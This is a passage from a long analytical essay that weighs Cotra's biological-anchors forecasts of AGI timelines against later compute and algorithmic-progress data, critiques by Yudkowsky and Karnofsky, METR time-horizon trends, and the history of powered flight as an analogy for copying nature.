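The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against real systems. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate from the previous section, a brain that runs for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher. According to Epoch AI, she went higher partly because engineers' devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that a low figure would have meant that AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, already had a substantial chance of using enough compute to be transformative.

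GPT-3 used about a tenth of the simple lifetime figure. Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, or two and a half lifetimes, but it lacked the general abilities of an educated adult. A lifetime's worth of computing was therefore not enough with the methods of 2022, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right for the brain.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest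 models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

By the simple calculation, most of these models took fewer than 100 human lifetimes of computing. That limit depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a lifetime is 10²² FLOP and the limit rises to 10,000 lifetimes. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range, the limit falls to one lifetime.

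Comparing the models with Cotra's anchors requires an adjustment because her figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch's data suggest, they would be 3⁶, or about 730, times as efficient after six years. A 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2026 would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above her lifetime anchor but still more than a hundred times below the short-horizon one. The models therefore acquired their abilities with less computing than the higher anchors in her distribution assume. This makes the evolution anchor look much too high, though a defender could reply that the abilities the models still lack are the ones that require the most computing.

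The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether Claude or a person learns more efficiently. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and the figure for a 32-year lifetime leaves out that evolution. Claude starts from random numbers, but it learns from text that took many people whole lifetimes to write. The figure for a training run also leaves out the experiments researchers ran beforehand to find a good method.

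### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong?

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for later years. In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander relies heavily on Crox's results and applies most of them to Cotra's model as well.

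| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the assumed 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing. They did not allow for longer training runs, which explains some of the difference in physical compute. About three-quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms.

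Small differences in yearly growth become large when they compound. Over five years, 3.6-fold yearly growth increases effective compute 600-fold, while 10.7-fold growth increases it 140,000-fold. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, covering that distance would take nearly 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than this calculation implies because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and algorithmic gains to run out. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's more complicated model, the model gave a date of 2030.

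Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained successive image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. That rate, about 1.7-fold a year, was already too slow compared with Epoch's figure of 3.0-fold for frontier AI.

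She then lowered it further because she expected slower progress towards a transformative model than in image classification. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving it. Nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model in this way. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and that it is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy improvements. Cotra had acknowledged, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

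Her limits on future progress look even worse than her rates. She allowed the lifetime requirement to fall only a hundredfold by 2100, which would take a little over four years at threefold a year. Efficiency gains in language models may not carry over fully to a transformative model, but it is hard to see why they would stop at a point that researchers may have passed around 2025.

The choice of anchor affects the forecast dates much more than an error in the brain's estimated FLOP/s would. If Cotra's figure for the brain was ten times too low, the model would have to be ten times larger and would need more examples too, so training compute might rise by up to a hundredfold. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would make up that difference in about two years. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to about 13 years of growth at that rate and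 23 at the slower one.

Alexander finds that this choice did little damage, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out. He considers a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible case, and using that alone would hardly have changed Cotra's median. He admits this may have been luck.

The biological inputs have not yet been confirmed. Crox could check growth in compute and algorithms because it had already happened, but his date of 2030 is still a forecast. Alexander's main evidence for that date is that it fits what other people now expect. Many of them have seen the same trends, so their agreement only weakly confirms it. AGI arriving in 2030 would support the combination of anchors, but if effective compute keeps growing this fast and AGI has not arrived by 2040, the anchors were too low.

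Cotra's framework can also produce very different dates depending on who chooses the inputs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that soon after her spreadsheet came out, he changed each input to the value he thought best and got a median of about 2030. Hobbhahn criticised her for treating important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single numbers. Using ranges would have put more probability on early dates. The published model put less than 10% probability on dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers current.

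Anthropic's disclosure suggests that even the corrected figures may overstate the role of hardware. If compute had grown 3.6-fold a year for six years from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, at least twice what most of that year's Claude models used. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. Anthropic is one company, and its largest models may be closer to the trend, but the disclosure is more evidence that Cotra's weakest input was the most important one.

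### Where forecasters look instead

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do, without estimating how much computing a brain performs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour has a time horizon of one hour.

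This differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A model can learn from short examples and still complete long tasks. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, yet they now finish work that takes people hours. That supports the reviewers who thought Cotra gave too much weight to long horizons.

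In 2025, METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to decide what length of task is enough. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once its time horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. A working month is about 160 hours, so at the latest rate public models would reach it in about nine months. METR's tasks are mostly in software, though, and the threshold is a guess, as Cotra's anchors were. This method still improves on hers because the remaining distance is a few doublings instead of twelve orders of magnitude, so an error in the threshold shifts the forecast by months or a few years.

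Extrapolation also fails when the trend changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before them. Growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before they answer.

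Figures that Kaplan discussed show how much this kind of training can add. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the index and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. A forecast based only on the scale of initial training would have missed most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

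The other approach is to model how much AI speeds up AI research, as Davidson began to do. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year and AI doubles the speed of research, then in the simplest case two years of progress happen in one, and algorithms improve ninefold that year. Better algorithms make AI better at research, which may speed up the work again. The gain would be smaller if researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments, or if good ideas became harder to find.

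Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and has contributed to more than 90%. This does not necessarily make the work a quarter faster, since people may still delay the remaining steps.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its main conclusion, as Zvi summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.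 Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

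## Is the brain a cautious bound on AGI, or the wrong yardstick?

People who forecast AGI from the brain often call their estimates cautious. Some mean that they are reluctant to predict AGI soon, and others that they are reluctant to assume it is far off, so an estimate that is cautious in one sense can be reckless in the other. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally that knowing how much computing the brain does is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the more modest use of brain figures to narrow the range of reasonable dates. Cotra's dates now look too late, as Yudkowsky expected, but mainly because one of the inputs already in her method was poor.

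### Two meanings of caution

Suppose that in 2020 an investor and a safety regulator ask an adviser when AGI will arrive. The adviser is unsure how fast the brain is, so he uses 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, instead of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. In Cotra's model, a brain figure 100 times higher could raise the training requirement 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that moves the forecast about seven years later. The higher figure is safer for the investor, who loses money if AGI comes later than promised. But it is riskier for the regulator, who needs safeguards in place before AGI arrives and would have them about seven years too late if the lower figure is right.

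Cotra used "conservative" as an investor would, for the estimate that puts transformative AI later. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative estimate, with a median of 2090 and a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and an "aggressive" one, with a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036. Karnofsky was also cautious. He usually calls something 60 to 65% likely when he would be mildly surprised if it didn't happen, but he gave transformative AI by 2060 only 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay with people who predict it. That rule is a poor way to decide when to start preparing, even though it may be a good way to decide what to believe.

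Humbali, the character in Yudkowsky's dialogue who worried about neurotransmitters, thinks that anyone unsure about AGI should shift their forecast later, because spreading probability over more years is humbler. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away, which spreads probability very thinly but also implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years. Being unsure of a forecast is therefore not in itself a reason to expect AGI later.

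Alexander ends *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the dispute, with a joke about a professor who says that the sun will explode in five minutes. A student who had misheard this as "five seconds" is relieved. Cotra's date of about 2050 was likewise reassuring only by comparison with something worse.

### Yudkowsky's case against the yardstick

Yudkowsky's objection to Moravec, that the computing AGI requires depends on what its designers know, applies to Cotra as well. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t when

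H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here H is the computing available, K is how much people know about building minds, and R is the computing required at that level of knowledge. H rises over time, and R falls as K rises, so H should eventually reach R. That made Yudkowsky confident that AGI would arrive at some point. But K has no agreed unit, and nobody knows R for any value of K. In his view the brain provides a single data point, which is how much computing evolution needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

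Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a mock law, according to which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If someone guesses that it now takes an IQ of 200, and the cleverest people have 190, the danger begins in 15 years. The arithmetic is right and the law might be true, but the date is worthless because the 200 is invented. He thinks Cotra's starting figures are invented too.

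*Biological Anchors* makes a similar objection with an imaginary Victorian scientist, who sees the Moon travel through space and predicts that people will too once they build ships as big as the Moon. The longest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long. If length doubles every 18 years, and the scientist's figure for the Moon's diameter is ten times too small, spaceships arrive in 2052, which is Cotra's median. Alexander chose the numbers to get that result. He also says the comparison fails because a longer ship is no closer to flying, while computing power can partly replace knowledge. With enough computing power, a programmer could play Go by searching every possible game, or keep evolving programs until one turned out to be intelligent.

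Yudkowsky's best-known example is energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI should need 20 watts too, or that it should have arrived in the nineteenth century, when engineers could first supply a machine with that much power. Brains use energy from food to pump ions across membranes, while chips switch currents through transistors, and anyone who knows this can see that comparing their power is useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky argues that brains and machines use computation just as differently. He thinks comparing their computation looks more reasonable only because people don't know the details.

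In a reply that *Biological Anchors* quotes, Karnofsky listed what would make him take a forecast based on watts seriously. AI would have to improve steadily as it put more power to useful work, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power use approached the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. He thought computing came much closer to meeting these conditions.

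He was right about the first condition, since language models have kept improving as developers trained them with more compute. But that doesn't show that a machine needs as much computing as a brain, and the comparisons meant to establish this are very loose. Cotra judged that AlphaStar used about as much computing as a honeybee and was about as impressive, and Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be impressive at. Christiano compared natural and engineered devices more broadly and found that nature was usually ahead, but by margins that ranged over five orders of magnitude. The 20-watt argument goes too far if it means that computing is irrelevant to AGI, but it is a fair reason not to treat the brain's figure as the amount a machine will need.

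Yudkowsky also argued that a machine could match the brain with fewer operations. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person does in half a second, such as recognising a face, can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can take about a billion steps in sequence each second. A fast serial machine can always do parallel work one piece at a time, but adding parts to a slow parallel machine won't always let it do serial work, because some steps need the result of the previous one.

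A serial machine can need far less computation than a parallel one to do the same task. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a serial machine can check the middle name, discard the half of the list that can't contain the right one, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A parallel machine with time for only one step has to compare all million names at once, which is about 50,000 times as much work.

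This is a good reason to doubt that AGI needs at least as much computing as the brain does. We still don't know how much of thinking resembles looking up a name, or whether anyone will find the program that needs less computing. Today's AI chips get most of their speed by doing thousands of calculations at once, so current models only partly use the serial advantage. Reasoning models probably use more of it, since they work through long chains of steps in sequence. Yudkowsky added that the brain wastes a great deal of energy, but that is weaker evidence, because an efficient program can run on wasteful hardware.

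He was also suspicious of Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put AGI 32 years away. Platt's law, a half-serious generalisation by Charles Platt, holds that forecasts always put AGI thirty years away. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, it matched the law poorly. After he removed predictions later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the median forecast put AGI 25 years away. Even if past forecasts had matched the law perfectly, that would only be a reason to check Cotra's inputs more carefully.

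### Dates or bounds?

Karnofsky accepted many of the criticisms. He thought transformative AI would almost certainly not come from one enormous run of trial and error, as Cotra's calculation assumes. A shortage of training data or of good learning environments might delay it even if computing power was plentiful, and a breakthrough, perhaps from neuroscience, might bring it much sooner. He therefore used her report to decide which probabilities he could take seriously.

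| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run they might need, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computing as all the animals in history had performed. Karnofsky assumes that engineers can use computing at least as intelligently as natural selection did, which makes evolution's total relevant even if nobody builds AGI the way evolution built brains.

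Karnofsky's limit of 50% for 2036 now looks the weakest of his limits. In a December 2023 update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn gave a median of 2030 or earlier, which puts more than half of his probability before 2036, and many forecasters now agree with him. They may be wrong, but plentiful computing by 2060 would be a reason to expect AGI by then without making an earlier date less likely. Karnofsky based the 2036 limit partly on the number of uncertain things that would have to go right. He also argued that computing would be too scarce by 2036 if AI had to train on long tasks. This second argument treats the brain-based figure as a minimum, which is not the use he set out to defend.

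In *Biological Anchors*, Cotra treats her median date as a central estimate, as a compromise between reasons it could be too late and reasons it could be too early. Her model estimates when developers could afford one particular route to transformative AI. Somebody might have taken that route or a cheaper one by then, so the date is a "soft upper bound", soft because the estimate itself could be wrong. But problems with data, testing or regulation could cause delays after the computing became affordable, making the date too early.

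Yudkowsky replied that even a soft upper bound assumes that the method works. If a method stops improving, more computing will not turn it into AGI. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably be enough, given decades of further work. So far Karnofsky's guess looks better, since language models have gone far beyond GPT-4. But developers have also added a lot of reinforcement learning, so this progress doesn't test the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind.

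An opponent in Yudkowsky's dialogue reasonably objects that if Cotra's route might never work, her date is not an upper bound, and Yudkowsky can't also call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair and separates two claims. He thinks we can learn very little from her method about when AGI will arrive, and he expects it sooner than she does because of his own view of AI.

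For people who insist on using biology, he suggests starting from evolution's total computation and moving towards that of one brain as designers learn more. Cotra's model already does something close to this, because her anchors cover that range and the computation required falls each year.

### How much depends on a few inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly amounted to one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. By Nostalgebraist's figures, a thousandfold increase in computing raised the model's probability of transformative AI from 34% to 52%, and roughly another ten-thousandfold raised it to 78%. The model should behave this way, because Cotra spread her uncertainty about the computing required over about 20 orders of magnitude, and more computing covers more of that range. But her answer therefore depends heavily on a price trend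 she had to extrapolate for decades.

Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that her forecast of algorithmic progress was based on very little. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that this remark mattered more than the main complaint, because most of her error came from that forecast.

Alexander's own experiment in 2022 had made the model look more robust than it was. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut developers' maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed slower economic growth. He also made the price of computing halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, and the training requirement halve every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of these changes partly offset each other, since lower spending and slower price falls delayed the date while faster algorithms brought it forward. Changing one input at a time would have shown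 more clearly which mattered.

Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers for uncertain rates. For example, a forecaster in 2020 might think that AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that effective compute is equally likely to grow 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year. Using only the middle rate, 6.2-fold, the forecaster would expect AGI in about 15 years. Using both rates, the forecaster would see an even chance of about 12 years or about 22. The single rate leaves out the earlier date, which matters most to anyone who has to prepare. Hobbhahn says he did not select only the changes that shortened his forecast.

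*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the whole style of estimation. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. The errors don't cancel this way if one of the guesses has no connection to the question, and averaging that guess with others doesn't fix it. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computing took place in nematode worms, whose brains had no bearing on how humans evolved. This is a strong objection to using the anchor in a central estimate, but a much weaker one to using it as an upper bound, because counting irrelevant worms only makes the bound higher than necessary.

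### When an existence proof limits the cost

The brain proves that general intelligence can run on the resources a brain uses, but developers also have to find the software. A shopkeeper who knows a safe's 12-digit combination can open it in ten seconds, while a burglar who tries one combination every second might need more than 30,000 years.

For the brain to put an upper bound on the date of AGI, four things must be true:

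- A computer can match the brain's performance at the estimated running cost.
- Developers can find the software at a price that has a known limit.
- That price becomes affordable, through cheaper computing or larger budgets.
- Nothing else, such as a lack of data or a legal ban, stops them.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Moravec's figure covered only the computation needed to run a mind. The lifetime anchor adds the computation needed for learning, but it is a bound only if developers can already build something that learns as well as a newborn's brain. The evolution anchor also includes the search for such a design, because evolution produced the brain without any prior knowledge. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* treats this anchor as the upper-bound estimate in Cotra's report.

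Repeating evolution would still take an environment that rewards intelligence, and possibly luck. Anyone who asks how much luck it took lives on a planet where evolution did produce intelligence, however rarely that happens. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, and each takes Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, a success would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP on average. Even evolution's total is therefore only a soft upper bound on the compute needed for AGI.

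Readers of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* discussed another way to limit the search. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing only up to a point, and that new algorithms let the improvement continue. Vanessa Kosoy reasoned that if researchers always found the next algorithm quickly, and evolution could not find any that researchers couldn't, machines would match the brain once they had as much computing power as it does, or sooner if the brain's algorithm was not the best. But Kosoy also noted that computers had passed Moravec's figure years earlier without producing AGI. Either his figure was too low or researchers do not find new algorithms that quickly.

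Chess shows how far hardware and software can replace each other. Christiano calculated that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But he added that the old software basically can't reach the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware, so software mattered more for getting that far. A developer with the wrong algorithm may likewise fail even with plenty of computing power.

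The brain alone never gives a lower bound on the resources AGI needs, because a design that uses fewer might also work. A lower bound needs a separate argument that no such design is possible, for example that evolution has already made the brain about as efficient as a general intelligence can be. Natural selection did favour efficiency, because brains use a lot of energy, but it had to work with slow, noisy cells and could only modify existing designs. "Computers are still less powerful than the brain" is therefore not a safe reason to rule out AGI, and a regulator who relies on it is being reckless.

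Treating the figure as a central estimate rather than a bound requires assuming that it is about as likely to be too high as too low. Yudkowsky rejected this assumption for the evolution anchor, arguing that designers who know anything at all should do better than blind search. The training compute of today's models supports him on this point.

### Did earlier dates require a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new kinds of AI that used computing in ways Cotra had not imagined. If deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was going to take until 2050, researchers would have three decades to find a method that needed less computing. If it was going to take much less time, her date was too late anyway. Astral Codex Ten concludes that deep learning succeeded sooner than she had assumed. Faster algorithmic progress, which her model already included, accounts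 for most of the shift to earlier dates, so the shift did not require a new paradigm. On this point, the evidence supports Karnofsky's view that the framework was worth keeping.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that models which spend more computing on each answer have changed the relation Cotra relied on between training compute and ability. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had differed by about a hundredfold. One commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long. The change was important, but it is a stretch to call reasoning models a new paradigm, because they are still large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computing.

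Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this. He wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it more than halved computing costs every two years, and algorithms have since improved faster than that. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each input. He did not expect it to succeed, but many large language models now use it. So he was right that knowledge would grow faster than Cotra assumed. His advice to throw out the whole model looks worse, because forecasters could correct its assumed rate of improvement when that proved too slow. They could not have made that correction if the new methods had used computing in a way unrelated to the old ones.

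He advised adopting policies that would work with no more than two years' warning. The typical forecast moved about twenty years closer in the six years after Cotra's report, without any change of paradigm, which is a good argument for taking his advice.

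## What does the history of flight show about copying nature?

Aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap their wings, so people who think AGI can do without neurons often use them as an example. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) uses them to ask whether intelligent machines need the brain's mechanisms. People who want engineers to learn from the brain correctly point out that the Wright brothers studied birds. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asked the more precise question of whether anyone could have used a measurement of birds to predict when aeroplanes would arrive. He found that they could have, but it is much less clear that the brain offers an equally useful measurement.

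### Why the brain would look complicated anyway

Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are not good reasons to expect transformative AI to take a long time. He thinks the brain would look exactly as it does even if a simple neural network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, were enough, because natural selection favours small, intricate brains either way.

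A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth much harder. A childhood ten times longer would give the animal more to learn from but also more chances to be eaten, so instincts are safer. Clever modifications take almost no extra resources to evolve, since millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations anyway. Some of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability. An animal that could learn anything but had no built-in interest in reproducing would leave few descendants.

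Evolved things are also generally hard to understand, even where a simple design does the same job. Before aeroplanes, few people realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways, so those who watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon without flapping guessed that the birds drew some mysterious lifting essence from the air.

In terms of probability, the brain's complexity is evidence that no simple design works only if complexity was more likely in that case:

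new odds = old odds × P(complex brain | no simple design works) / P(complex brain | a simple design works)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no simple design works. Suppose also that the brain was certain to be complex if no simple design works, and 99% likely to be complex if one does. Learning that the brain is complex then raises the probability that no simple design works from 50% to only 50.3%. The 99% is just an illustration, but anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's reasons should choose a similarly high number.

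The argument removes a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't give a reason to think a simple design will work. Kokotajlo leaves open how much "special sauce" (design knowledge that size and training can't replace) AI needs.

He also proposes a test for anyone who argues that AGI is far off because brains have some property X that machines lack. They need to show two things:

- Transformative AI requires X.
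- X will still be hard to build once developers can train networks as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime.

He thought someone could make a good case that data efficiency passes both parts, but he wasn't convinced that the premises were true.

Sceptics about flight could have been wrong about what a flying machine needed or how soon people could develop it. In 1895 they could have said that birds use energy far better than any machine. That was true, but a machine could fly without matching them. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that the Wright Flyer of 1903 carried each kilogram about a fiftieth as far as an albatross does on the same energy. Sceptics could also have said that nobody knew how to steer and balance a flying machine. An aeroplane does need control, but the Wrights worked out how to achieve it within a few years.

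### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo suspected that flight had depended mainly on the power-to-weight ratio of engines, the power an engine delivers per kilogram. He then looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines, mostly from before 1910. Engines had improved over time, and powered flight began at about the time their ratio matched that of bird muscle.

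Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes steam engines look worse than they were, perhaps by a factor of two. The bird figure comes from one species, but Kokotajlo thinks a twofold error in it would not change the overall picture much.

Engineers therefore did not need to copy feathers, flapping or soaring, yet a forecaster who knew the strength of bird muscle could have picked roughly the right decade for powered flight. This counts against claim (a), that replication is necessary, and gives some support to claim (c), that the brain's resources help forecast when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's counterpart to bird muscle is the lifetime anchor, and he calls flight only weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon after developers reach that anchor. The anchor is also much harder to measure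 than the power of a muscle, which a physiologist can measure directly. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Was power what held inventors back?

Kokotajlo guessed the key quantity before he saw the data, but he already knew what a successful aeroplane looks like. A forecaster in the 1880s might instead have tracked the weight of building materials or how well people understood wings.

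For flight, this objection is weaker than it looks, because the importance of power follows from mechanics. In level flight, lift equals weight and the engine has to overcome drag, so each kilogram of aircraft needs:

power = g × v / (L/D)

Here g is 9.8 metres per second squared, v is the speed, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. An aircraft flying at 14 metres per second with a ratio of 7 needs about 20 watts per kilogram, ignoring losses in the propeller. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley wrote that flight only needed an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. He was right about which quantity mattered, but he expected success soon, and it took 94 years. Nobody has a comparable equation for how general intelligence depends on a network's size and training.

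The equation also shows that flight did not strictly require matching birds' power-to-weight ratio. An aircraft that flies at 5 metres per second with a ratio of 20 needs only about 2.5 watts per kilogram. In 1979 the Gossamer Albatross, a very light aircraft with long wings, crossed the English Channel powered by its pilot's pedalling. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Bird muscle was a good guide to the decade of powered flight only for the kind of aircraft that people could design and build in about 1900. With the knowledge and materials of 1979, they could have flown with much weaker engines. Yudkowsky similarly objected to Cotra that the computing AGI requires depends on how much its designers know.

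A powerful engine wasn't enough for controlled flight, either. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine of about 360 horsepower lifted off its track, but he had no adequate way to control it in the air. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine similar in weight to the Wrights' with more than four times the power. His aircraft still crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

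The Wrights solved most of the control problem before they had an engine. From 1899 to 1902 they experimented with a kite and three gliders, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and learned to turn by twisting the wings and moving a rudder. Wilbur had noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers used that principle without copying the birds' anatomy. Orville later compared learning from birds to learning a magician's trick, because the important details are easy to see only after you know how the trick is done. Anyone searching a brain for useful algorithms may have the same difficulty.

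Kokotajlo replies that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined the decade in which it was invented. This fits the failures of Maxim and Langley, provided that somebody else would have solved control within a few years. That assumption is plausible, since several inventors were working on the problem, but we can't confirm it from the one history we have.

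He also argues that extra power makes the design problem easier. He says engines a hundred times stronger would allow crude designs, such as a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later admitted that this example was wrong, because a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft. Its designer would still have to solve a control problem, even with plenty of power. The argument works better for AI, because developers can use extra computing power to test thousands of designs automatically, whereas a stronger engine does not help designers find a better wing.

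### Is flight a typical case?

Kokotajlo wanted a wider study of technologies with natural counterparts, and said that if flight proved typical, that would be strong evidence for early AGI. But flight may not be typical. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be the easier problem. Still, something that rarely evolves can be easy to engineer. People have used wheels for thousands of years, although no animal rolls on them.

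Using the Sun as a benchmark gives the wrong date for commercial fusion power. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, and by the end of the 1970s experimental reactors had exceeded the temperature of its core, but commercial power stations did not follow within a few years. The core produces only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, and the Sun is bright because it is enormous. A useful reactor has to be much hotter than the Sun's core, so matching the core's temperature was the wrong target.

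Running resembles the AGI problem more closely than flight does. In *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024), Samuel Burden, Maxwell Donelan and colleagues separately compared the power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control of animals and robots. With few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better, yet animals were much better runners. The team concluded that an animal's parts work together better than a robot's do. In CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024), the engineer Kaushik Jayaram called it "confounding" that robots are not significantly better than animals at moving through natural environments.

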